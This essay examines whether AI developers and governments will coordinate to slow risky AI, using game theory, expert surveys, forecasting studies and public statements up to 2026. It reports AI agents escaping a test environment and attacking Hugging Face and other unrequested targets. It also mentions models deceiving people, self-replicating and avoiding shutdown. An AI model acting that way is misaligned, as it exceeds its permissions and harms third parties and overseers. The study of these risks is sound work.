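# Will AI Developers and States Coordinate on Safety? The Assumptions Behind the Expectation and the Evidence for Each

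## The claim that developers and states will coordinate, and its five assumptions

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese companies are close behind. Some of the people who run these companies, and many outside researchers, think that much more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use them to do enormous harm, or the systems might pursue their own aims in ways people could no longer stop. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability.

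Many people who take this danger seriously are still hopeful, often because they expect the companies and governments involved to notice and act together if things become bad enough. The coordination claim is the expectation that AI developers and states will jointly contain serious AI risk before it causes catastrophe. If it is true, developers can slow down whenever safety research falls behind; otherwise, much depends on how careful each of them chooses to be while its rivals press on.

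### A forecast, a possibility and a plan

The coordination claim takes three forms. Some people predict that developers and states will coordinate, some say only that they could, and others propose how they should. Evidence for one form may not support another.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the prediction on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He expected to see "companies that are fierce competitors starting to collaborate on AI safety", and governments and the public wanting to act. He argued that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine systems very different from the ones they use every day, and that today's systems make mistakes and so do not feel powerful. Once AI does feel powerful, he thinks, companies will become far more paranoid. He did not say when this would happen. Even if all of it does, coordination could still come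 too late, because wanting to act does not by itself produce an effective limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), was more specific in *An Alien Mind*. "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", he wrote in September, until the industry has shared safety bars. This is both a prediction and a hope, and the same essay gives a reason to doubt the prediction. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier.

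The most detailed plan for coordination comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and stopping dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications in use. In the July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) call the proposal "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today". They add that the political will for it does not yet exist, so they are proposing coordination, not predicting it. Companies have plans too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI had called for an international organisation able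 to slow frontier development when needed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan in September 2026.

### Grace's case that coordination is possible

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has argued since *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear an AI would be disastrous should at least consider not building it. She went further in *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026) and questioned whether coordination is especially hard.

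Her short essay argues mostly through questions. She grants that coordination sounds infeasible in the abstract, because it brings to mind geopolitics, arms races and game theory. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and all four are supposedly powerless to stop the race. She asks whether a mutual pause would not happen if they talked and decided on one, and suggests that they could win over the other people needed and work out the verification and policing. One of those people is the leader of China, and she lists what might stand in the way: nobody has his phone number, he would refuse to talk, no reason or incentive could move him, he wants AI however dangerous it is to his own country, or the Americans have nothing to offer him. She evidently finds none of this convincing. She doesn't feel like the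 executives "are bringing their A game to this", though they are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation.

Grace's argument works fairly well against the claim that coordination is impossible. The people whose agreement matters most are few, and talk of arms races tends to hide that. She makes it plausible that the four could stop if they jointly "decided" to, but leaves open how they would come to want that while each watches the others. Her list of obstacles in Beijing also omits the ordinary possibilities that China's leader doesn't believe in the danger or doubts that the Americans would keep their word.

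Readers who replied to *An easy coordination problem* on a discussion forum questioned how freely the executives can act. One distinguished between power that executives own and power they borrow, arguing that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold positions that may depend on continued AI progress, and that even Musk, who owns more, needs capital from investors who expect growth. Another said that companies are partly autonomous and that chief executives control them less than they like to suggest. A third pointed to overconfidence and a willingness to gamble. For example, two companies might each prefer a 49 per cent chance of controlling everything, with a 2 per cent chance of destroying the world, to a guaranteed half share. These are opinions from anonymous readers, but the claim about borrowed power can at least be checked by observation.

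The summer of 2026 offered a partial test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July for an international framework that could slow development, and Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for this with White House officials. In August OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. OpenAI's decision counts in Grace's favour, because it shows that a chief executive can order at least a limited pause. But two of her four did not pause together, even though both were on record about the danger. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described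 executives urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. These executives either lack the power that Grace credits them with or do not want to be the first to use it.

### Four small games

Game theory can describe how people who see a danger might fail to avert it. Each player chooses an action, and a table lists each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A combination is stable (an "equilibrium") if no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the first two tables, the players are developers or states that can hold back or race, and player A's payoff comes first.

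Axios called the situation of the AI companies a classic prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 1 each, when both would have gotten 3 by holding back.

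Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a race to superintelligence is a different game, which they call a trust dilemma and others call a stag hunt. (Their printed table transposes the two unequal cells. The version here follows their definition.)

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to hold back if B does, and to race only if B races. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. Write *a* for A's payoff when both hold back, *b* when only A does, *c* when only B does and *d* when both race. Holding back is rational for A when

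*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

With the stag-hunt numbers, this comes to *p* > 1/9, so A should hold back if it thinks there is even a 12 per cent chance that B will. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, no value of *p* is high enough to make holding back the better choice for A.

Which game the parties are in therefore matters a lot, and that depends on the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racers overestimate this payoff, since winning may bring no decisive advantage and haste makes a loss of control more likely. They lower it from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because at 3 a player still loses nothing by racing, and does better by racing if its rival races too. The payoff must be below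 3 for a true stag hunt. At 2, for example, holding back is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Their case therefore needs the deterrence and enforceable agreements that they go on to discuss.

With more than two players, a party can also free ride, benefiting from the restraint of others without restraining itself. Suppose there are five developers, and a developer that restrains itself loses 3 units but gives 1 unit of safety to each of the five, itself included.

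| Other developers holding back | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for holding back too** | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Payoff for not holding back** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each developer gets 2 more by leaving the restraint to others. Yet if four developers restrain themselves and one refuses, the four still get 1 each, compared with 0 if no developer restrains itself. An agreement can therefore still benefit its members when there is a holdout, a party that refuses to join.

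The last idea is the hazard externality, which is the part of the danger from one party's speed that falls on others and that the party doesn't consider when deciding how fast to move. This externality can exist even if the party has no rival.

| | Gain to the developer | Harm to the developer | Harm to everyone else | Developer's balance | Total balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its pace** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
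| **Speeds up** | 3 | −1 | −9 | 2 | −7 |

A developer that would perish along with everyone else has a reason for caution even without an agreement, but it counts only its own share of the harm. Askell and colleagues observe that most industries limit this problem through regulation, liability and customers who avoid unsafe products, and they suggest that this is why drug companies do not compete by cutting safety. All three work less well for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a model is, and no company could pay the full damages for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

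### The five assumptions

The coordination claim needs five things to be true. Each can be false while the other four hold.

*Shared risk perception* means that the parties who matter believe in the same danger, at about the same time, and know that the others do. Suppose inspectors and laws are ready, but one major government regards superintelligence as science fiction. That government would slow down if it saw a danger. Because it doesn't, it believes it would do best by racing while others hold back, so it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rival who is playing a stag hunt. Better information may not change its mind, because some well-informed people, including many superforecasters (forecasters with an outstanding record), think the risk is low. Askell and colleagues warn that even parties who are concerned may never start to cooperate if they wrongly think that others do not share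 their concern.

*Verifiable commitments* means each party can find out whether the others keep their promises. Without it, two governments may both prefer mutual restraint and still race, because each has to guess at *p*. Katzke and Futerman reply that checks can be far from perfect when the threshold is as low as one in nine. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identify a further problem, which is that sometimes no level of inspection can prove compliance without exposing too many military secrets. Katzke and Futerman consider superintelligence a relatively easy case, since an attempt to build it would need huge and visible data centres. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

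*Restraint under competition* means that a party that sees the danger will slow down even though a rival may gain from it. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how this can fail even when everyone understands the risk. In the example, the United States thinks that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an ASI if it builds one. If it does not, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers the result, whether loss of control or Chinese military dominance, just as bad as losing control itself. The United States therefore builds the ASI. Verification would not help, because it would only confirm that the other side is still at work.

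*Laggard compliance* is the assumption that laggards, the developers and states that could catch up if the leaders slowed, will accept the same limits as the leaders. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. In one of the four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader fears catastrophe and pauses, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. The leader's restraint then changes who builds the dangerous system and perhaps delays it a little. Grace's cast of four chief executives and one head of state leaves out much of this problem, because it excludes Meta and the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them.

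*Timely state action* means that governments can impose effective rules before anyone uses the dangerous system. This matters even if every developer already agrees, keeps its word and submits to checks, because a voluntary pause costs money every month and binds only those who joined it. A new company can start up, or investors can replace a cautious chief executive. Inspectors need governments to let them into foreign data centres, and antitrust law, which exists to stop harmful collusion, may hinder private agreements between rivals. If this assumption failed, the damage would come more slowly than with the other four, because developers who kept their word could wait for the law. Coordination would break down if they lost patience before the law arrived.

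### How the assumptions combine

As an illustration, if each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The case for expecting coordination would then be more likely to fail than to hold, even though each assumption was probably true.

The assumptions are not independent, though, because a warning incident (an alarming event short of catastrophe) can change the likelihood of several at once. One such incident affected both belief and restraint. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and he began to speak of pacing, which means developing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

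So take a second case. With probability 80 per cent the world is favourable and each assumption has a 95 per cent chance of being true. Otherwise the world is unfavourable and each has only a 20 per cent chance. Each assumption, taken alone, is exactly as likely as before:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80.

But the chance that all five hold is much higher:

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.20⁵ ≈ 0.62.

Knowing only that each assumption is 80 per cent likely therefore leaves the joint probability anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, depending on how the assumptions are correlated. Correlation can raise the joint probability, but it also makes the assumptions more likely to fail together. In the unfavourable world, all five hold only about 3 times in 10,000, and when coordination fails there, several assumptions tend to have failed at once.

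Multiplying the probabilities can also make coordination look less likely than it is. Dividing the argument into more assumptions can shrink the product. For example, ten assumptions at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent. The product is also the chance that every assumption holds, but coordination may still happen if one assumption fails and another makes up for it.

Verification can partly replace trust. In a stag hunt, evidence that a rival is complying raises *p*, even if nobody thinks well of the rival. In a prisoner's dilemma that evidence is useless, because racing against a rival who holds back gives the highest payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which supplies information, from enforcement, which changes payoffs. A penalty of 2 on anyone who races would turn the 4 in the first table into 2 and the 1 into −1, and holding back would then be best whatever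 the rival did. But such penalties need governments, so coordination would depend on timely state action instead of trust.

A large lead can also reduce the need for laggards to cooperate. A developer a year ahead could pause for perhaps most of a year without being overtaken. Roussel and colleagues find that racing dominates when the two sides are nearly level, and Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the frontrunners are close. But pausing uses up the lead, and Axios reported in July that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap.

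Shared risk perception is the hardest of the five assumptions to replace. A law can bind a company whose managers think the danger is imaginary, but enough legislators have to believe the danger is real to pass that law. Coordination across borders requires enough governments to believe it too.

### What the opposite claim assumes

People who believe coordination must fail also make assumptions. They assume that rivals will not reciprocate and that partial agreements are useless. If they think this failure matters, they also assume that uncoordinated development will end badly.

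The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued from the first of these when it opposed a moratorium on superintelligence. As Roussel and colleagues recount, it pointed out that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment, shortly after a public call for a ban. That shows what one company planned when nobody was offering it a deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that one side's racing can provoke the other to race by persuading it that restraint is hopeless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This is evidence against the pessimist, but Rendall and colleagues also think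 that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and a government that stays out of the race for that reason has little reason to sign a treaty against superintelligence.

The idea that partial agreements are useless is weaker. In the free-riding table, four out of five developers were still better off with an agreement than without one. Rivals can also cooperate on much less than a halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list joint work on safety techniques, misuse prevention and verification methods, none of which requires anyone to stop competing. Pessimists still have one good argument, which is that when a follower is close behind and unafraid, limits that bind only the more careful developers may give that follower the lead.

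Estimates of how likely uncoordinated development is to end in catastrophe vary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Roussel and colleagues, drawing on surveys of researchers, assign a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe to racing, which is very high but still means that most races would not end in one. People who regard AI as a "normal technology", one that societies absorb over decades, would put the risk lower still. If they are right, a failure to coordinate would do far less harm than the pessimist supposes. The probabilities of the pessimist's assumptions must also be multiplied together, and three independent assumptions at 80 per cent each have only about a 51 per cent chance of all being true.

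## Surveys and forecasts of how experts and the public see the risk

Roussel and colleagues drew their 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. The longest-running series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, Grace's group. It questioned researchers for its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

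The main question on risk was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

The median had doubled from 5 per cent a year earlier, but researchers' concern probably grew much less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, and Grace (2022) noted that the median in an earlier round was close to the divide between 5 and 10 per cent, where a small change in the sample can move it from one to the other. The mean is steadier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that it was 16.2 per cent in 2023, so it rose by only about two points.

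Nine out of ten people invited did not answer, and they may differ from those who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down the 2023 round. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that four versions of the question got similar answers, which addresses the wording but not the possibility that people like Dietterich stay away. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at these venues, and this biases the results in the other direction. Results can depend heavily on who answers. When *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a similar question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the median answer was around 50 per cent.

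### Two attempts to settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice brought together people who disagree about the risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave specialists and superforecasters incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent and of extinction at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics replied that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and, with a dozen other topics to discuss, had too little time to absorb them.

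FRI therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

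| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| **Concerned** | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate of the risk than the least worried member of the concerned group. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

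Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the public and political response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were beginning to react. One went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because the new mood made "coordination and slowdown/stop of capability research more likely". Without these three revisions, the group's median would have stayed at 25 per cent. The median therefore fell because of growing faith in coordination, and the sceptics' arguments contributed little.

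### How much of the low estimate rests on regulation

A forecast of catastrophe averages over futures in which society responds well and futures in which it doesn't. If *q* is the chance of an effective response, then

risk = *q* × (risk with the response) + (1 − *q*) × (risk without it).

A sceptic's risk estimate may be low because they think the danger is small or because they assign a high *q*. In the second case, the estimate already assumes that coordination is likely, so it can't be used to argue that coordination is unnecessary.

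Rosenberg and colleagues quote at least five of the eleven sceptics as expecting guardrails, controls or some other organised defence, and they list the adequacy of society's response as one of four main areas of dispute. One sceptic, under the alias "Kim", had become more confident since ChatGPT's release that governments would regulate AI. Another, "James", said his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since their worry made a serious effort to address the risk more likely.

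The participants also forecast the risk on the condition that particular events happened by 2030, and FRI worked out from their answers what they implied if the events did not happen. These are the medians:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk with / without | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI regulation** | 50% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 36% | 18% / 28% |
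| **Intergovernmental AI safety effort** | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 25% | 17% / 22% |
| **Six-month pause** | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 5% | 9% / 22% |
| **Mandatory testing** | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 80% | 21% / 21% |

Six of the eleven sceptics would lower their forecast of the risk if the regulation passed, and the other five would not change theirs. Even without the regulation, the sceptics' median forecast is only 0.14 per cent. They based their forecasts mostly on other considerations, above all how hard it is to kill everyone and how slowly the world usually changes.

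This test is limited because it covers regulation by 2030, while the forecast runs to 2100. Most participants also seem to have considered what a world that passed such laws would be like. It may have passed them because AI had turned out to be dangerous, which would hide some of the laws' benefit. The sceptics gave a median chance of 20.4 per cent that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group. Coordinated decisions could lead to that outcome, but so could high costs, so it is unclear how much of the probability reflects coordination.

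In 2023, the concerned group saw the most benefit in a coordinated pause. A six-month pause would have cut their median estimate of the risk by more than half, but they gave it a 5 per cent chance of happening.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Their views could be much closer than their numbers, depending on how likely each thinks a slowdown is.

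### What shared perception requires

Two governments that both put the risk at 10 per cent may still want different policies. One that fears engineered viruses will want to restrict who can use a model, while one that fears losing control of AI will want to limit what anyone trains. Researchers also worry about different things. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent said that AI making false information easier to spread warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent of whom named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. These results are compatible with a median of 10 per cent, because people can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

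*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more reason to expect coordination, because it suggests that many experts see the race itself as a danger. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of them had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars, a far lower bar than extinction. The five risks from which the experts expected the most severe harm included competitive dynamics, along with dangerous capabilities and weapons.

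The parties must also expect the danger at about the same time. FRI's two groups gave nearly the same chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were also similar, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A government that expects the danger in 2450 has little reason to stop a training run now. FRI's continuing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows a smaller gap of the same kind. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of forecasts,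 while the median expert expected far less than the heads of the leading AI companies.

Experts agree even less on the remedy. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster than now, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. More safety research was backed by 72 per cent, but it would require little sacrifice from anyone who wants to keep building. People can still want the same remedy while disagreeing about the probability of catastrophe. One of FRI's sceptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity, since both were far too high.

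Finally, each party has to know that the others are worried. Published surveys could help correct the mistaken beliefs about rivals that Askell and colleagues warn of, if people trust the respondents. In FRI's study, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. If they did, the sceptics' median would rise to 1 per cent. For the concerned group, one of the most informative questions was whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds. Each group looked to its own peers, and officials in Beijing may likewise care more about what Chinese scientists think than about the median from an AI Impacts survey.

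### Whether the incidents of 2026 moved opinion

The AI Impacts survey and the 272-expert study predate the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, so they can't measure its effect. Pollsters surveyed the American public both before and after the breach. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one.

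The two polls do not establish that worry rose, even though the September figures add up to 53 per cent and the later figure is 63, because the polls used different wording. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten might call it "moderate" but would hardly call it "likely". The polls do show that about half of Americans were already worried nine months before the breach. In the September poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. A pause had more support on the left (58 per cent) than on the right (44 per cent). These views may matter in Washington, but the poll did not cover China, whose agreement a treaty would also need.

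There is less evidence on researchers. The publication Cybernews polled 103 of them from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible, and another 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey, quite possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. A single small poll cannot show that anyone changed their mind, but at least one prominent researcher seems to have done so. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano said in September that he now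 saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

FRI's sceptics were mostly unpersuaded by theoretical arguments, but they said in advance which events would raise their forecasts. Their median would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, if evaluators such as METR found that an AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown, and would reach 1.3 per cent after a series of increasingly deadly incidents. In 2023 they gave these events a 1 per cent and a 0.25 per cent chance, respectively, of happening by 2030. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, but it was a real event, and asking the same eleven people again would be a good test of whether warning incidents create shared perception. The effect on the gap between the groups might still be small. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer to the METR question would, on average, close only about 5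 per cent of it.

### Cheap answers from people who do not decide

Few of these respondents could stop a training run or sign a treaty. The beliefs of a few executives, investors and officials matter most for coordination, and a median across 1,580 published researchers is at best indirect evidence of those beliefs. The median could mislead in either direction, since company leaders expect faster progress than most experts but also have more to lose from a pause.

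Respondents also lose nothing by telling a pollster that AI development should pause, while a chief executive who orders a pause may lose customers and staff. In the YouGov poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many Americans who fear AI are presumably using it too. That doesn't make them insincere, because one person's abstention would not make anyone safer. A developer that expects its rivals to carry on can make much the same argument about its own restraint.

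## What companies and governments have said about the risk, 2023 to 2026

Public statements by chief executives and heads of government bear more directly on the coordination claim than any survey, but they are harder to trust because the speakers have a stake in what others believe about them. In the stag hunt above, a player who secretly plans to race gets 2 if the other holds back and only 1 if the other races too, so that player has as much reason to sound worried as one who plans to hold back.

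A statement is therefore good evidence of a belief only if someone without the belief would probably not have made it. What its author stands to lose by making it can matter more than how alarming it sounds. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a worried chief executive would sign a letter, and a 60 per cent chance that an unworried one would. If both types were equally likely beforehand, the chance that a signatory is worried is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If signing had such serious drawbacks that only 10 per cent of the unworried would do it, the chance would be 90 per cent.

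### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement, which named models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves, as a possible source of severe risk. China did not sign it.

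Governments gave up almost nothing by signing these texts, which did not oblige them to limit any model. The Bletchley Declaration still had some value for building a shared view of the risk, because the United States and China both signed a text containing the word "catastrophic", and each knew that the other had signed.

Several governments put less emphasis on safety in 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France turned the next summit into an "AI Action Summit" about economic opportunity. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which China did sign. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, had produced a code of conduct in 2023 that covered biological threats and self-replicating models, but its 2025 statement on AI does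 not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, again without binding commitments.

Kraus considers the Trump administration a major cause of this turn, but France had changed course earlier. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later, in late 2023. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former digital minister, warned that the act "could kill Mistral". The French government may have reversed its position to protect a national company, without changing its mind about the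 danger. This is a reason to doubt that declarations will survive competition. It also makes the silence about safety in 2025 weak evidence that governments had stopped believing in the risk. Several of the safety institutes kept testing models together, and Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI.

### The letter and the essay

In July 2026, AI company employees signed a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said this was needed because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a pause. The signatories included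 Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, Meta AI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, and OpenAI's Pachocki.

Comments from some signatories show how little they had to agree on to sign. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence of how many would use it. Employees whose own bosses had signed also risked little by signing.

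On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the field had to slow down. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had criticized people who think about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and demand extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Two developments then changed his mind about the need to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face breach a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he argues that even an extra year or two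 now could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
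3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

For the third step, Amodei ranks possible deals with China by difficulty, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He also argues that if democracies alone slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

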